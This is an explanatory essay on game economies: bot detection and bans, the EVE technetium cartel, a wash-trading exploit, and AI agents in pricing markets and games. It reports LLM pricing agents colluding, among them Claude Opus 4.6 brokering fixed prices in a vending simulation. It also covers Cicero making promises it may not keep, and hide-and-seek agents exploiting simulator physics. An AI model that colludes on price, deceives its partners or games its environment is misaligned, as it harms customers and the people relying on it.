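The conclusion is probably right, but the test was very unlikely to contradict it. Even if sellers had passed on the whole tax, their average price would have risen only from 49.5 to about 50 cents, far less than sellers' prices usually differ. For the earlier example bot, which earns $2 a day, a 1% tax cuts earnings to $1.98 and lowers the break-even ban rate from 20% to 19.8%.

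The price of gold is also a poor measure of how much people bought. If anyone can start a farm, competition keeps the price near the cost of running bots, so half the customers could quit without changing it much. The study had no figures for the quantity of gold sold, as its authors acknowledge.

### Telling bots from people

Even with all of these measures, operators still have to find bots. They compare how accounts behave, trace links between accounts and read reports from other players. These methods raise suspicions, and operators have to decide how strong a suspicion justifies a ban. If they set a lower threshold, they catch more bots but also ban more people by mistake.

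Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when bots are rare. Let b be the share of accounts that are bots, s the share of bots that the detector flags, and f the share of honest accounts that it also flags. The share of flagged accounts that really are bots is

(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Chess.com closed 0.52% of its active users' accounts for cheating in January 2026, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). If a similar share, 0.5%, of a game's million accounts were bots, a detector that flagged 95% of bots and 1% of honest players would flag 4,750 bots and 9,950 honest players. If the operator banned every flagged account, about two thirds of the bans would be wrong. For 99% of the bans to be right, the detector could flag no more than about one honest player in 20,000.

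If 5% of accounts were bots, 83% of those the same detector flagged would be bots. Once an operator removes most of its bots, a larger share of the accounts it flags will be people, so it has to be more careful.

Operators can require a second kind of evidence before banning a player. If a second detector had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, only about 100 honest players would fail both tests, along with 4,512 bots, and 98% of the bans would be right. But detectors tend to make mistakes about the same players. Two of the three top-ranked *RuneScape* players whom Gerhard described in 2014 played about 13 hours a day on average. Such players look odd by almost any measure, and they are also among the game's most devoted customers.

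Player reports are another kind of evidence, but people can abuse them. *Old School RuneScape* players worried that bots were falsely reporting people who killed them to get them banned, according to GamesRadar+'s *MMO community fears PvP bots have formed a "cartel"*. Most reports don't lead to a ban. Chess.com received over 1.2 million reports in the month when it closed 152,000 accounts, or about eight per closure, although several people may have reported the same cheat.

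Jagex gives few details about its mistakes. In early 2024 it was banning 67,000 *Old School RuneScape* accounts a week and had found only 38 wrongful bans on appeal that year, according to PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* (2024). Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) puts wrongful bans at less than 1% but doesn't specify the total. That would mean fewer than 890 mistakes if the total is the 89,000 appeals Jagex had processed since September, or up to 44,000 if it is all 4.4 million bans that year. The 38 and the 1% both come from Jagex, and neither would include people who didn't appeal. When Jagex did lift a ban, the most common reason was that a hijacker had used the account, so the detector had correctly flagged the account even though its owner wasn't responsible.

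Secrecy about how bots are detected makes mistaken bans harder to challenge. Gerhard said that Jagex waited a random few days before banning a bot, so that its owner couldn't tell what had given it away. As a result, many owners were playing normally when the ban came and thought it was a mistake. An innocent player who is banned can't tell what triggered the ban either. As of September 2025, players still wanted more transparency in ban appeals, according to Jagex's *Player Support Roadmap*.

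After a faulty round of bans, Jagex lost confidence in its evidence and lifted every ban from that period, although it thought most of the accounts were probably bots. The typical wrongful ban lasted about eight hours, according to Jagex's *An update on recent bans*. Jagex could be this lenient because a bot it had let back in could do little harm before it was banned again.

### What a count of bans measures

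Official figures for *RuneScape* have grown greatly. Jagex's *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017) gives a monthly total, Jagex (2024) covers 2023 and early 2024, and the company's end-of-year report covers 2025. The latest figure, from Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026), runs to the beginning of June.

| Game | Period | Accounts banned | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
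| *Old School RuneScape* | October 2017 | 237,923 | 238,000 |
| Both versions of *RuneScape* | 2023 | over 6.9 million | 575,000 |
| *Old School RuneScape* | early 2024 | 67,000 a week | 290,000 |
| *Old School RuneScape* | 2025 | 4.29 million | about 360,000 |
| *Old School RuneScape* | January to May 2026 | over 6.2 million | 1.2 million |

These numbers don't show how many bots remain. Suppose that owners add A new bots a day and that the operator bans a share h of the existing ones each day. If N is the number of bots in the game, then

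N(t+1) = N(t) + A − h × N(t)

The number of bots, N, settles at A/h, where h × N equals A and the operator bans as many bots each day as owners create. Better detection lowers N but doesn't change the number of daily bans once N has settled. Gerhard wrote that before the 2011 update, 200,000 suspicious accounts entered *RuneScape* every day and Jagex took several weeks to ban each one. At that rate, a 30-day delay would leave 6 million bots in the game and a one-day delay would leave 200,000, but Jagex would ban 200,000 accounts a day in both cases.

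A sudden improvement in detection temporarily raises bans while the operator clears the backlog. The 7.7 million bans after the 2011 update equal about five and a half weeks' worth of accounts at 200,000 a day. The rise in 2026 could be another backlog, or owners could be making more bots. Jagex described the problem similarly in its 2024 statement: "As fast as we ban them, new bots are made."

The company was answering players who accused it of sparing bots to inflate its player numbers. A large ban count is a convenient reply to that charge, but it could equally mean that the game has many bots.

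Ban totals also depend on how operators count. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) explains that when one account uses a bot, the company bans every account that belongs to the same player, so not all of the 3,165 automation bans it gives as an example were for accounts that had used a bot. The company also suspends most automatically created accounts before anyone can log in with them. Counting those suspensions would add thousands of bans without removing any active bots. In September 2019 the company banned 2,822 accounts for botting, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Security Report* (2019), but the similar totals don't show that EVE had as many bots in both years.

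Prices are a better guide to bot activity. Notebookcheck reports that the prices of heavily botted items in *Old School RuneScape* rose by 40% to 90% in 2026, and that players found places empty where bots used to crowd. Bots had presumably been supplying much of these goods, though new content or a change in demand could also raise prices. Some bots were still active in the free part of the game.

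An operator could estimate how common bots are by picking accounts at random and investigating each as carefully as it would a disputed ban. If 20 out of 1,000 turned out to be bots, the true share would probably be between 1% and 3%. Repeating this every month would show whether bots were becoming rarer, regardless of how many accounts were banned. The result would be a minimum, because bots that fooled the investigators would go uncounted.

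## Cartels and collusion among players of EVE Online, 2003 onward

EVE Online's operator allowed players to fix prices, corner markets and lie to each other, so cartels had much less reason to hide than bot owners, who break the rules. Players and journalists therefore wrote about the cartels while they were operating.

### Why EVE suits cartels

Because EVE's players share one universe, a group that controls a material controls it for everyone. Players make nearly all of the goods, so the game rarely sells a good at a fixed price that would limit what a cartel can charge.

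The rules did not forbid this either, according to Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2010). Engadget's *EVE Evolved* (2009) describes how the player Dark Shikari bought up essential equipment at an enemy's outpost and relisted it at ten times the price, more than doubling his starting capital of 1.5 billion ISK. In *War spikes in the Eve Online universe* (2014), the economist Yanis Varoufakis treated such conduct as the purpose of the game, in which players aim to "corner markets, to forge cartels" and orderly models of competition don't apply. EVE's own economist had said in 2007 that its mineral markets worked as Adam Smith predicted. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because anyone can mine an asteroid for minerals, while an alliance can keep others away from a moon.

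The freedom to deceive also makes agreements hard to keep. In 2009 a senior administrator of Band of Brothers, then one of EVE's most powerful alliances, defected to its enemy Goonswarm and disbanded it from within. Koster argued in *The EVE upset* that the operator should want such events, because newcomers tend to join the largest groups, which therefore keep growing. In 2017, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *'You will lose both hands'*, the chief diplomat of Circle of Two stole over 1.5 trillion ISK in assets and sold Goonswarm the station where most of Circle of Two's 4,000 members kept their ships. No court in EVE would have enforced a price-fixing agreement, so the players who made one had to enforce it themselves.

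### The technetium cartel

Every Tech 2 ship and module, the advanced versions of EVE's standard equipment, required technetium. Players extracted it from certain moons in null-security space, the outer part of the map, where there are no police and player alliances hold territory. Most of these moons lay in the north. *February Financial Report* (2013), a post by an EVE trader, compared a database of moons with a map of territorial control. By this rough count, one coalition and its allies controlled 81.1% of technetium moons. A rival coalition had announced a cartel in neodymium, another moon mineral, but neodymium moons were spread over 36 regions and the coalition's leading alliance held only 22.7% of them.

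A technetium moon produced 100 units an hour, or 72,000 in a 30-day month. In a December 2011 forum post, *The 10 resons why Technetium needs a nerf*, Hemmo Paskiainen (2011) gave a price of about 101,000 ISK a unit. At that price each moon made 7.3 billion ISK a month before costs, five times the income from a neodymium moon. The post counted 269 technetium moons, so together they brought in about 2 trillion ISK a month. Alliances used this money to replace ships their members lost in battle, which made members more willing to fight.

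Moon mining was easy to disrupt, because a small fleet could attack the station that did the mining and force it into a protective state in which mining stopped. EVE News 24's *Moments in History* (2018) describes how such raids became common in 2010 and 2011 and made it harder for alliances to pay for lost ships. On 11 April 2012, the Northern Coalition alliance tried to take two moons from allies of Goonswarm's coalition, the CFC. Later that month, CFC diplomats proposed an agreement to the other large powers.

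The result was the Organisation of Technetium Exporting Corporations, or OTEC. EVE News 24's *PL threatening to break OTEC* (2014) lists its members as Goonswarm, Ev0ke, Test Alliance Please Ignore, Pandemic Legion and Northern Coalition. They agreed to keep the price up and not to attack each other's technetium moons. Together they held about 90% of the supply, and their market teams cooperated to sell less of it.

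Goonswarm also tried to raise demand by destroying ships that players would have to replace. It had already attacked players who mined ice, a source of fuel, and its leader, The Mittani, wrote that this tripled the price of one fuel. In 2012 it financed Hulkageddon, an existing contest that rewarded players for blowing up Hulks, mining ships that contained technetium. Players destroyed ships worth about 2 trillion ISK in two months, until the operator strengthened the mining ships. Over one weekend in late April, Goonswarm attacked traders around Jita, EVE's main market, and destroyed another 540 billion ISK.

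Members used force to protect the arrangement. On 8 May, Goonswarm, Northern Coalition and Pandemic Legion assembled over 700 players to defend one of Pandemic Legion's moons against an outside alliance, Against All Authorities. Pandemic Legion drove the attackers off by itself, but outsiders could see from the fleet that an attack on one member could bring in the others. EVE News 24 mentions no production quotas or audits, so it isn't clear how members would have known if one was secretly selling more than it had promised.

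### How much of the price came from the cartel

The price rose to about 180,000 ISK by July 2012, some 80% above its December level. The timing suggests that OTEC raised it, but players had complained of a technetium cartel before OTEC existed. In the December thread, a trader called Akita T replied that a real cartel would have pushed the price above 250,000 ISK. Akita T said most owners sold as quickly as they could to traders, who then held out for higher prices, making it look like there was a cartel.

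Scarcity could explain much of the later rise too. Players wrote in *Fixing Tech*, a 2012 forum discussion, that stockpiles had run out, leaving the moons as the only source. A Goonswarm member pointed out in *Implications for the proposed Technetium changes* (2012) that two other moon minerals had once passed 180,000 ISK although their moons were widely spread. Those minerals had been the scarcest ingredient in Tech 2 production at the time, as technetium was in 2012. He had an interest in playing down the cartel, but the comparison is fair.

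The price record alone can't separate the cartel's effect from that of the shortage, and attacks on mining ships also raised prices. OTEC's clearest effect was on income, because members no longer had to defend their moons from each other. Players disagreed about how much it reduced fighting. In *New dev blog* (2012), another forum thread, Grath Telkin of Pandemic Legion described daily fights over technetium moons, while an opponent could think of only one serious attempt to take any since the pact began.

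### How the operator ended it

The operator, then called CCP Games, made technetium easier to replace rather than punishing anyone or forbidding the agreement. In July 2012 one of its designers, CCP Fozzie, announced in *Tech is fine l2p* that players would be able to make platinum technite, which was made with technetium, from cobalt, a common moon mineral. He expected that players would rarely use most such recipes, which would act as a "pressure valve" if a mineral's price rose too high.

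The new recipe limits the price of technetium in a way that players could calculate. The normal process turns 100 platinum and 100 technetium into 200 platinum technite an hour. In the version CCP settled on, 100 cobalt and 10 platinum make only 20, so ten units of cobalt replace one of technetium and each unit of product uses ten times as much fuel. If c is the price of cobalt and F the cost of an hour's fuel, the two methods cost the same when the price of technetium is

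T = 10c + 0.09F

Manufacturers should switch to cobalt when technetium costs more than T. One player put the fuel cost F at 177,360 ISK and assumed cobalt would stay practically free, which makes T about 16,000 ISK. But cobalt moons were only about four times as common as technetium moons, so there was not enough cobalt to replace all the technetium, and cobalt was bound to become more expensive. In December 2012, a player in *How was Tech nerfed?* (Antisocial Malkavian, 2012) put T at roughly 130,000 ISK, which implies a cobalt price of about 11,400 ISK at the same fuel cost.

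The announcement lowered the relative value of technetium moons before the new recipe reached the game. In late July, CCP Fozzie wrote that a technetium moon was worth five times as much as the next best kind, down from eleven times. The ratio had been about the same in December 2011. He wanted technetium to remain the best moon mineral for the time being, so the first change was only meant to cut the cartel's profits.

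The second change did much more. CCP Fozzie (2013), in *Resource Shakeup in Odyssey*, announced new recipes that moved value from technetium to the four rarest moon minerals. CCP Games' *Resource Rebalancing in Odyssey* shows, for example, that one component now needed two nanotransistors, which contain technetium, instead of five. CCP also added rare minerals to 227 existing moons, which a program chose at random. Players at a convention supplied the program's starting number so that nobody could accuse staff of favouring an alliance.

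Prices had collapsed by August 2013, when a player asked in *Technetium and Nanotransistors* (george harries, 2013) whether the end of the cartel was responsible. Another player answered that it had contributed, but that the new recipes mattered more. The promise not to attack lasted longer than the high prices. Northern Coalition broke it by going to war in Venal, a northern region, but the other members kept it. In January 2014 Pandemic Legion threatened to end the agreement and invade the north if the CFC sent its largest ships to a war elsewhere.

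### When a cartel holds

Economists ask whether a member of a cartel gains more by keeping the agreement or by breaking it. Let C be what a member earns each month in the cartel, D what it earns in the month it cheats, and P what it earns each month afterwards, once the others retaliate. Let d be the weight on the future, so that a profit of 1 next month is worth d today. A member that never cheats earns C every month, which is worth C/(1 − d) in total. A cheat earns D once and P from then on, so cooperation pays if

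C/(1 − d) ≥ D + d × P/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (D − C)/(D − P)

Suppose a cartel member earns C = 10 per period by cooperating, D = 18 in the period it cheats, and P = 4 in every period after that. The member will stay in the cartel only if d, the weight it gives the next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 8/14, or about 0.57. With d at 0.5, staying is worth 20 and cheating is worth 22, so the member cheats. With d at 0.6, staying is worth 25 and cheating is worth 24, so the member stays.

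If the others take k months to notice, the cheat earns D in each of those months, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

| Situation | D | C | P | Smallest d that holds the cartel together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Cheating adds little | 12 | 10 | 4 | 0.25 |
| The others also destroy the cheat's stations | 18 | 10 | −10 | 0.29 |
| The others take four months to notice | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.87 |

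OTEC had a great advantage as a cartel because its members could gain little by cheating on price. A factory that breaks a price agreement can run extra shifts and take its rivals' customers, but a moon's output is fixed at 100 units an hour. A member that cheated could sell only its own output and any hidden stock. It could gain far more by seizing another member's moons, but the members had agreed not to attack one another.

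Spies help cartel members notice cheating sooner. Alliances with thousands of members leak constantly, and EVE News 24's report of Pandemic Legion's private threat came from members of the coalition allied with it. Stealing a moon is impossible to hide, but secret sales through spare characters are harder to trace, which may be one reason OTEC's defence arrangements left a clearer record than its control of supply.

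Retaliation lowers P. Pandemic Legion's threat shows that members could also threaten the pact over unrelated disputes, which gives a cartel more ways to punish a member but also lets those disputes destroy it. A bad reputation lowers P further, because an alliance that breaks one treaty will find it harder to get the next. EVE's single universe strengthens this effect because an alliance has nowhere else to start again, although an individual player can return under a new name.

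The weight d also includes the chance that the arrangement will survive until next month. If a member's d would otherwise be 0.95, but a rule change has a 50% chance of ending the cartel's profits in the member's view, the member should use a d of 0.475, which is too low to sustain the cartel in the basic case. An operator can therefore weaken a cartel just by announcing a change.

### The faction warfare exploit

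A few weeks after OTEC began, five players from Goonswarm made a fortune from a different scheme. In faction warfare, players enlist with one of the game's computer-run empires and fight players enlisted with its enemies. With the Inferno expansion in May 2012, they began earning loyalty points for killing enemy players. They could exchange the points for equipment at their empire's store and sell it for ISK.

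A kill earned one point for every 10,000 ISK of ship and cargo destroyed, according to *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012), written by one of the five. A point was worth far less than 10,000 ISK, so the designers expected nobody to profit from killing their own characters. Aryth's reaction to the formula was that dividing by 10,000 "will not save them".

The group enlisted spare characters on opposing sides, loaded cargo onto one and had another blow it up. A bug helped them at first. Some of a ship's cargo survives its destruction, and the game paid for the surviving part as well. They collected what survived and destroyed it again until nothing was left. Suppose half the cargo survives each time. Then a datacore, an item that the game valued at 317,000 ISK, earned

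31.7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 63.4 points

which is almost exactly the 63.5 that Aryth reports. A datacore from the store cost 25 points and 25,000 ISK, so each one yielded 38.5 extra points at about 650 ISK apiece. Aryth gives a cost of 1,390 ISK a point, but even that was well below the 2,000 ISK or so that a point fetched when they sold the goods.

CCP fixed the bug, which cut the reward to 31.7 points. Each datacore then yielded only 6.7 extra points, at about 3,700 ISK apiece, and the scheme lost money. The group needed the game to overvalue the cargo, so they worked out how it set values. They guessed that the game averaged the price of every sale in EVE over about three months, and tested this by selling each other an implant that normally sold only five to ten times in that period. The game's value for the implant rose sharply.

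If an item has n real sales at price p, and the group adds m sales to itself at price q, the average becomes

A = (n × p + m × q)/(n + m)

If an item has eight real sales at 1 million ISK and eight sham sales at 99 million, the game values it at 50 million and awards 5,000 points for destroying one. The sham sales cost little more than fees, because the group pays itself. Financial regulators call this wash trading. The five chose a faction store item that nobody used, bought it repeatedly at inflated prices in a remote part of the map, and waited for the average to update, after which each point cost them 81 ISK.

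The players who exploited faction warfare claimed to have made 5 trillion ISK. Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) puts this at $175,000, though a CCP spokesman told Prima Games that the company hadn't verified the total. At July's technetium price, all the technetium moons in the game together would have needed about six weeks to produce that much. The players sold so many implants that implant prices collapsed. They also donated points to their side to raise its rank, which made its store cheaper, and their fellow soldiers thought their own efforts had raised it.

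CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) ruled that the scheme was an exploit because it let players print loyalty points, even though they paid some ISK to do it. The five players had used it for about two weeks before they reported it. CCP seized the points and the goods, returned the ISK the players had put in, and left their accounts in good standing because they had come forward. The player who made the report received the usual reward for informants. CCP added that players should report a flaw before using it.

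The scheme needed both collusion and a badly chosen measure. With an accurate average price, the group would have destroyed 10,000 ISK of goods for each point and lost heavily. If the reward had not depended on the average, the sham sales would have misled a few shoppers and earned the group almost nothing. The formula worked only if buyers and sellers were independent and killers and victims were enemies. Five people with enough spare characters, or one person with more patience, could break both conditions. AI agents that earn rewards for prices, ratings or completed deals are open to the same abuse if one owner controls both parties.

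CCP punished no one for OTEC but confiscated the proceeds of the exploit. The two cases differ in where the profit came from. The cartel charged other players more, which moved ISK from one player to another, whereas the exploit created points out of nothing. CCP changed the rules in both cases.

### Pricing software that learns to keep prices high

The alliances negotiated a treaty and the five players planned in a private channel, but software may be able to keep prices high without doing either. *No need for conspiracy* (2012) describes a simulated market in which sellers who changed their strategies often enough all ended up offering similarly poor value for money, even though they had made no agreement and each was only trying to increase its own payoff.

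Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied collusion using programs that learn prices by trial and error. Two programs acted as sellers, each repeatedly choosing one of 15 prices. Each kept a table of how well every price had worked after each combination of the previous round's prices, and tried random prices less often over time. The programs could not send messages and began with no knowledge of the market. With costs of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and a monopolist's price about 1.92.

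On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit of a perfect cartel, the programs typically reached between 70% and 90%. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next round, and both then returned to the old level over several rounds. Each program had learned to punish price cuts, so neither gained by making them.

The cartel condition shows why this was possible. In that market, each seller earns about 0.338 a round at the monopoly price and 0.223 under competition. A seller that cheats for one round can earn about 0.412. The smallest d that meets the condition is therefore (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. The researchers set d at 0.95, so the programs had plenty of reason to cooperate if they could learn how.

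Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average in the main experiment. Programs that changed prices once a minute would need more than a year and a half, and would lose money while they experimented. Language models don't have this problem, because they start with some information about markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The copies set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They came close to monopoly profits when their instructions stressed not undermining profits, and set lower prices, though still above the competitive level, when reminded that lower prices sell more goods.

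Later tests let the models talk to each other. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sellers in a simulated auction market. Sellers that could message each other colluded more, though the tendency varied between models and was also affected by pressure from a simulated authority. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which several models ran competing vending machines and were told to make as much money as possible. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices, $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Such plans can fail, as they did when AI agents tried to monopolise copper in a persistent world.

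Researchers disagree about how much of this collusion would persist in a real market. Calvano and colleagues found that it weakened as sellers joined, with two sellers capturing 85% of the possible gain from colluding, three capturing 64% and four capturing 56%. Even four sellers earned far more than they would have under competition, but markets often have more than four.

The learning rule may matter more. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learned only from the price they had charged with programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned in the same round. The first kind ended up with high prices, while the second came close to the competitive price. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that such programs may get stuck at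 high prices because they stop experimenting too early. That would also hurt customers, but better software would fix it, whereas it would only strengthen a cartel that works by punishment. The retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed is evidence that at least some of their programs had learned to punish.

Language models seem less sensitive to this problem and more sensitive to differences between sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that matched models charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when some sellers cared less about future profits, and to 7% when some had less data than others. Adding sellers or pairing language models with trial-and-error programs also broke up the collusion. But a large model and a small one still colluded, with one leading on price and the other following. Sellers who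 rent the same pricing agent would have few of the differences that broke up collusion.

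## Learning agents against human players, 2017 to 2022

The pricing programs described above learned by competing with each other. Between 2017 and 2022, AI companies also entered trained agents in games against thousands of people, many of whom set out to find the agents' faults. Each of those agents could play only one game, while newer ones are much more general. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which Moufarek and Bolton describe, plays many games with an ordinary keyboard and mouse and follows instructions in plain language. The older contests remain useful because a single agent played against a large population and there is a record of who won.

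### OpenAI's Dota players

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI started with a simpler one-on-one version. Its bot learned by self-play, or playing against copies of itself, and within a month it went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes skilled players' attempts to beat the company's Dota 2 bot. On a Monday in August, the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot had never played an opponent who did this, so it misjudged which fights it would win. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's practice games. On Thursday the bot won all six of its games against Sumail, whom other professionals had expected to figure out how to beat it. Sumail then won two out of three games against the previous day's version.

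OpenAI also let visitors at a tournament play over 1,000 games against the bot, using any tactics they liked. Some got the game's computer-run soldiers to chase them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Others bought items that made them faster than the bot, killed it early and built on that lead. A third method was to land several difficult attacks in the first moments, which only very good players could do. One of OpenAI's testers also learned a strategy from the bot and surprised a leading professional with it.

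The five-hero version, OpenAI Five, trained for ten months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it played 80% of its practice games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older ones. It used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and ordinary scripts chose its purchases. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil.

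A few days later OpenAI opened Five to the public for a long weekend, in an event it called the Arena. It wanted to find out whether people could exploit Five as they could the one-on-one bot. Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often as soon as they fell behind. Without those games, Five won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0%.

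Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories. According to GamesBeat, teams with at least one victory won 24% of their games, which means they played about 175. The other 3,164 teams played about 7,080 games and won none. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that one team won ten games and that three others won three in a row. (These counts don't quite fit together, since they would need at least 44 victories.)

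Luck can't explain the streaks, because a team with a 0.6% chance of winning each game would win three in a row about once in five million attempts. The teams had more likely found something that worked repeatedly, as Pajkatt had, than just been very good, since Five had just beaten the world champions twice. Five couldn't correct the fault over the weekend. The Arena used the version that had beaten OG, and Five trained only by self-play, so its losses to people didn't change how it played.

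### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

*StarCraft II* is a war game in which two players gather resources and command armies in real time. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, beat two professionals in private matches in December 2018, but critics objected that it was faster and more precise than any person. The next month, one of those professionals, MaNa, won a live match against a version with a more restricted view of the map. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* reports that he found a way to make it manage its units badly.

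DeepMind then changed AlphaStar's interface and training. The new version saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that raising this limit in a simplified test made the agent weaker, possibly because it spent its training on fine control instead of varied strategies.

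The bigger change in training dealt with a weakness of self-play. An agent that practises only against itself may learn to beat its current habits and forget how to beat its old ones, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Researchers measure how far an opponent could take advantage of an agent with its exploitability:

exploitability = (what the best possible opponent wins against the agent) − (what that opponent would win against perfect play)

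Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Against an opponent who chooses at random, the player breaks even on average, just as a perfect player would. But an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, gaining an average of 0.1 points a round. Against perfect play that opponent would average zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

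DeepMind trained a league of agents with different aims. The three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat every opponent and played most often against those they struggled to beat. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to a friend who helps a player train by attacking the player's weak points. All the agents started from one that had learned to imitate human games and already played better than 84% of human players.

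In the simplified test, main agents trained without exploiters had a rating of 1,540, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824. On this scale, a 284-point lead corresponds to winning about 84% of games. Pure self-play produced an agent with a high rating, but it lost some of its ability to beat earlier versions of itself. It won only 46% of games against its most difficult past version, while the method DeepMind chose won about 70%.

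In 2019, DeepMind tested AlphaStar in Europe on Battle.net, Blizzard's public server. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains that players could choose whether to face it, and Vice reports that most agreed. Players did not know which games were against AlphaStar, and a loss to it counted towards their rating as usual. AlphaStar did not learn from these games. The final version won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

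Hiding the agent proved difficult. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays showed the accounts doing things that were nearly impossible for a person. DeepMind began switching accounts regularly. Game operators look for the same signs when they trace bots, but these players found them without access to logs.

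Because of this secrecy, the ranking measures something different from the Arena results. People on the ladder used their normal strategies, and few could have met AlphaStar often enough to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly measure how well the agent would withstand repeated play. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses, and Dave Churchill, who researches *StarCraft* programs, thought the agent was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. The exploiters probably reduced such weaknesses, but the ladder games don't show by how much.

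### Cicero in online Diplomacy

Meta's Cicero played *Diplomacy*, a board game of conquest in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players need each other's support to advance but can break their promises, so Cicero had to win people's cooperation as well as beat them.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains why self-play alone wasn't enough to train their agent, Cicero. In a two-player game with a winner and a loser, an agent that reaches perfect play by practising against itself will do well against anyone. But Diplomacy players need allies, and an agent trained only against itself can learn conventions that people don't share. Cicero therefore learned from 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages, and its later self-play penalised moves that differed too much from how people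 play.

Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far. It then chose a move for itself and a move for its partner that would help Cicero and that the partner might plausibly make. This pair of moves, called an intent, guided the language model that wrote the message. Filters removed messages that were nonsense or didn't match the intent. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. In a test of 126 game situations, experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the state of the game.

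Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The seven players in each game divide a fixed total, so the opponents' average follows directly from Cicero's. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero averaged 1.8 times that.

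Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. Peter Park and colleagues argued in 2024 that it had made promises it never intended to keep. Cicero's design gives some support to both views. Messages about the current turn reflected the move Cicero planned to make when it sent them. For later turns, the intent came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year wasn't tied to any plan of Cicero's. A filter also removed messages that would worsen Cicero's position by revealing too much, such as a planned attack. The dispute is partly about whether a promise is a lie when the program that made it had no plan for that turn, though a player who relied on the promise could lose territory either way.

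Players also didn't learn that they were negotiating with an AI until the study was over, although the website tells its users that it has taken part in AI research. One player wrote after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but nothing came of it. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the five-minute turns helped hide Cicero's mistakes, because people in a hurry make similar ones. *Diplomacy* players expect some lying, so the games are weak evidence of how people would react to the same conduct from an agent that handled their rent or wages.

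### Agents that find exploits

Trained agents can find faults in a game that its builders missed, just as people found the faults in OpenAI's bots. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. Hiders had some time to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, but they got no direct reward for doing so.

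| Approximate number of games played | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
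| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage. Agents could ride boxes, which the researchers called box surfing, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the ground. If an agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. As with Habitat's doll prices, the code ran as written, but its developers had not thought through what it allowed.

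Agents also took advantage of the game's physics. Packt Hub describes hiders that pushed ramps out of the play area by abusing the way objects collide, and seekers that shot into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle. Some hiders ran away endlessly with a box until the researchers added a penalty for leaving the area. OpenAI says agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

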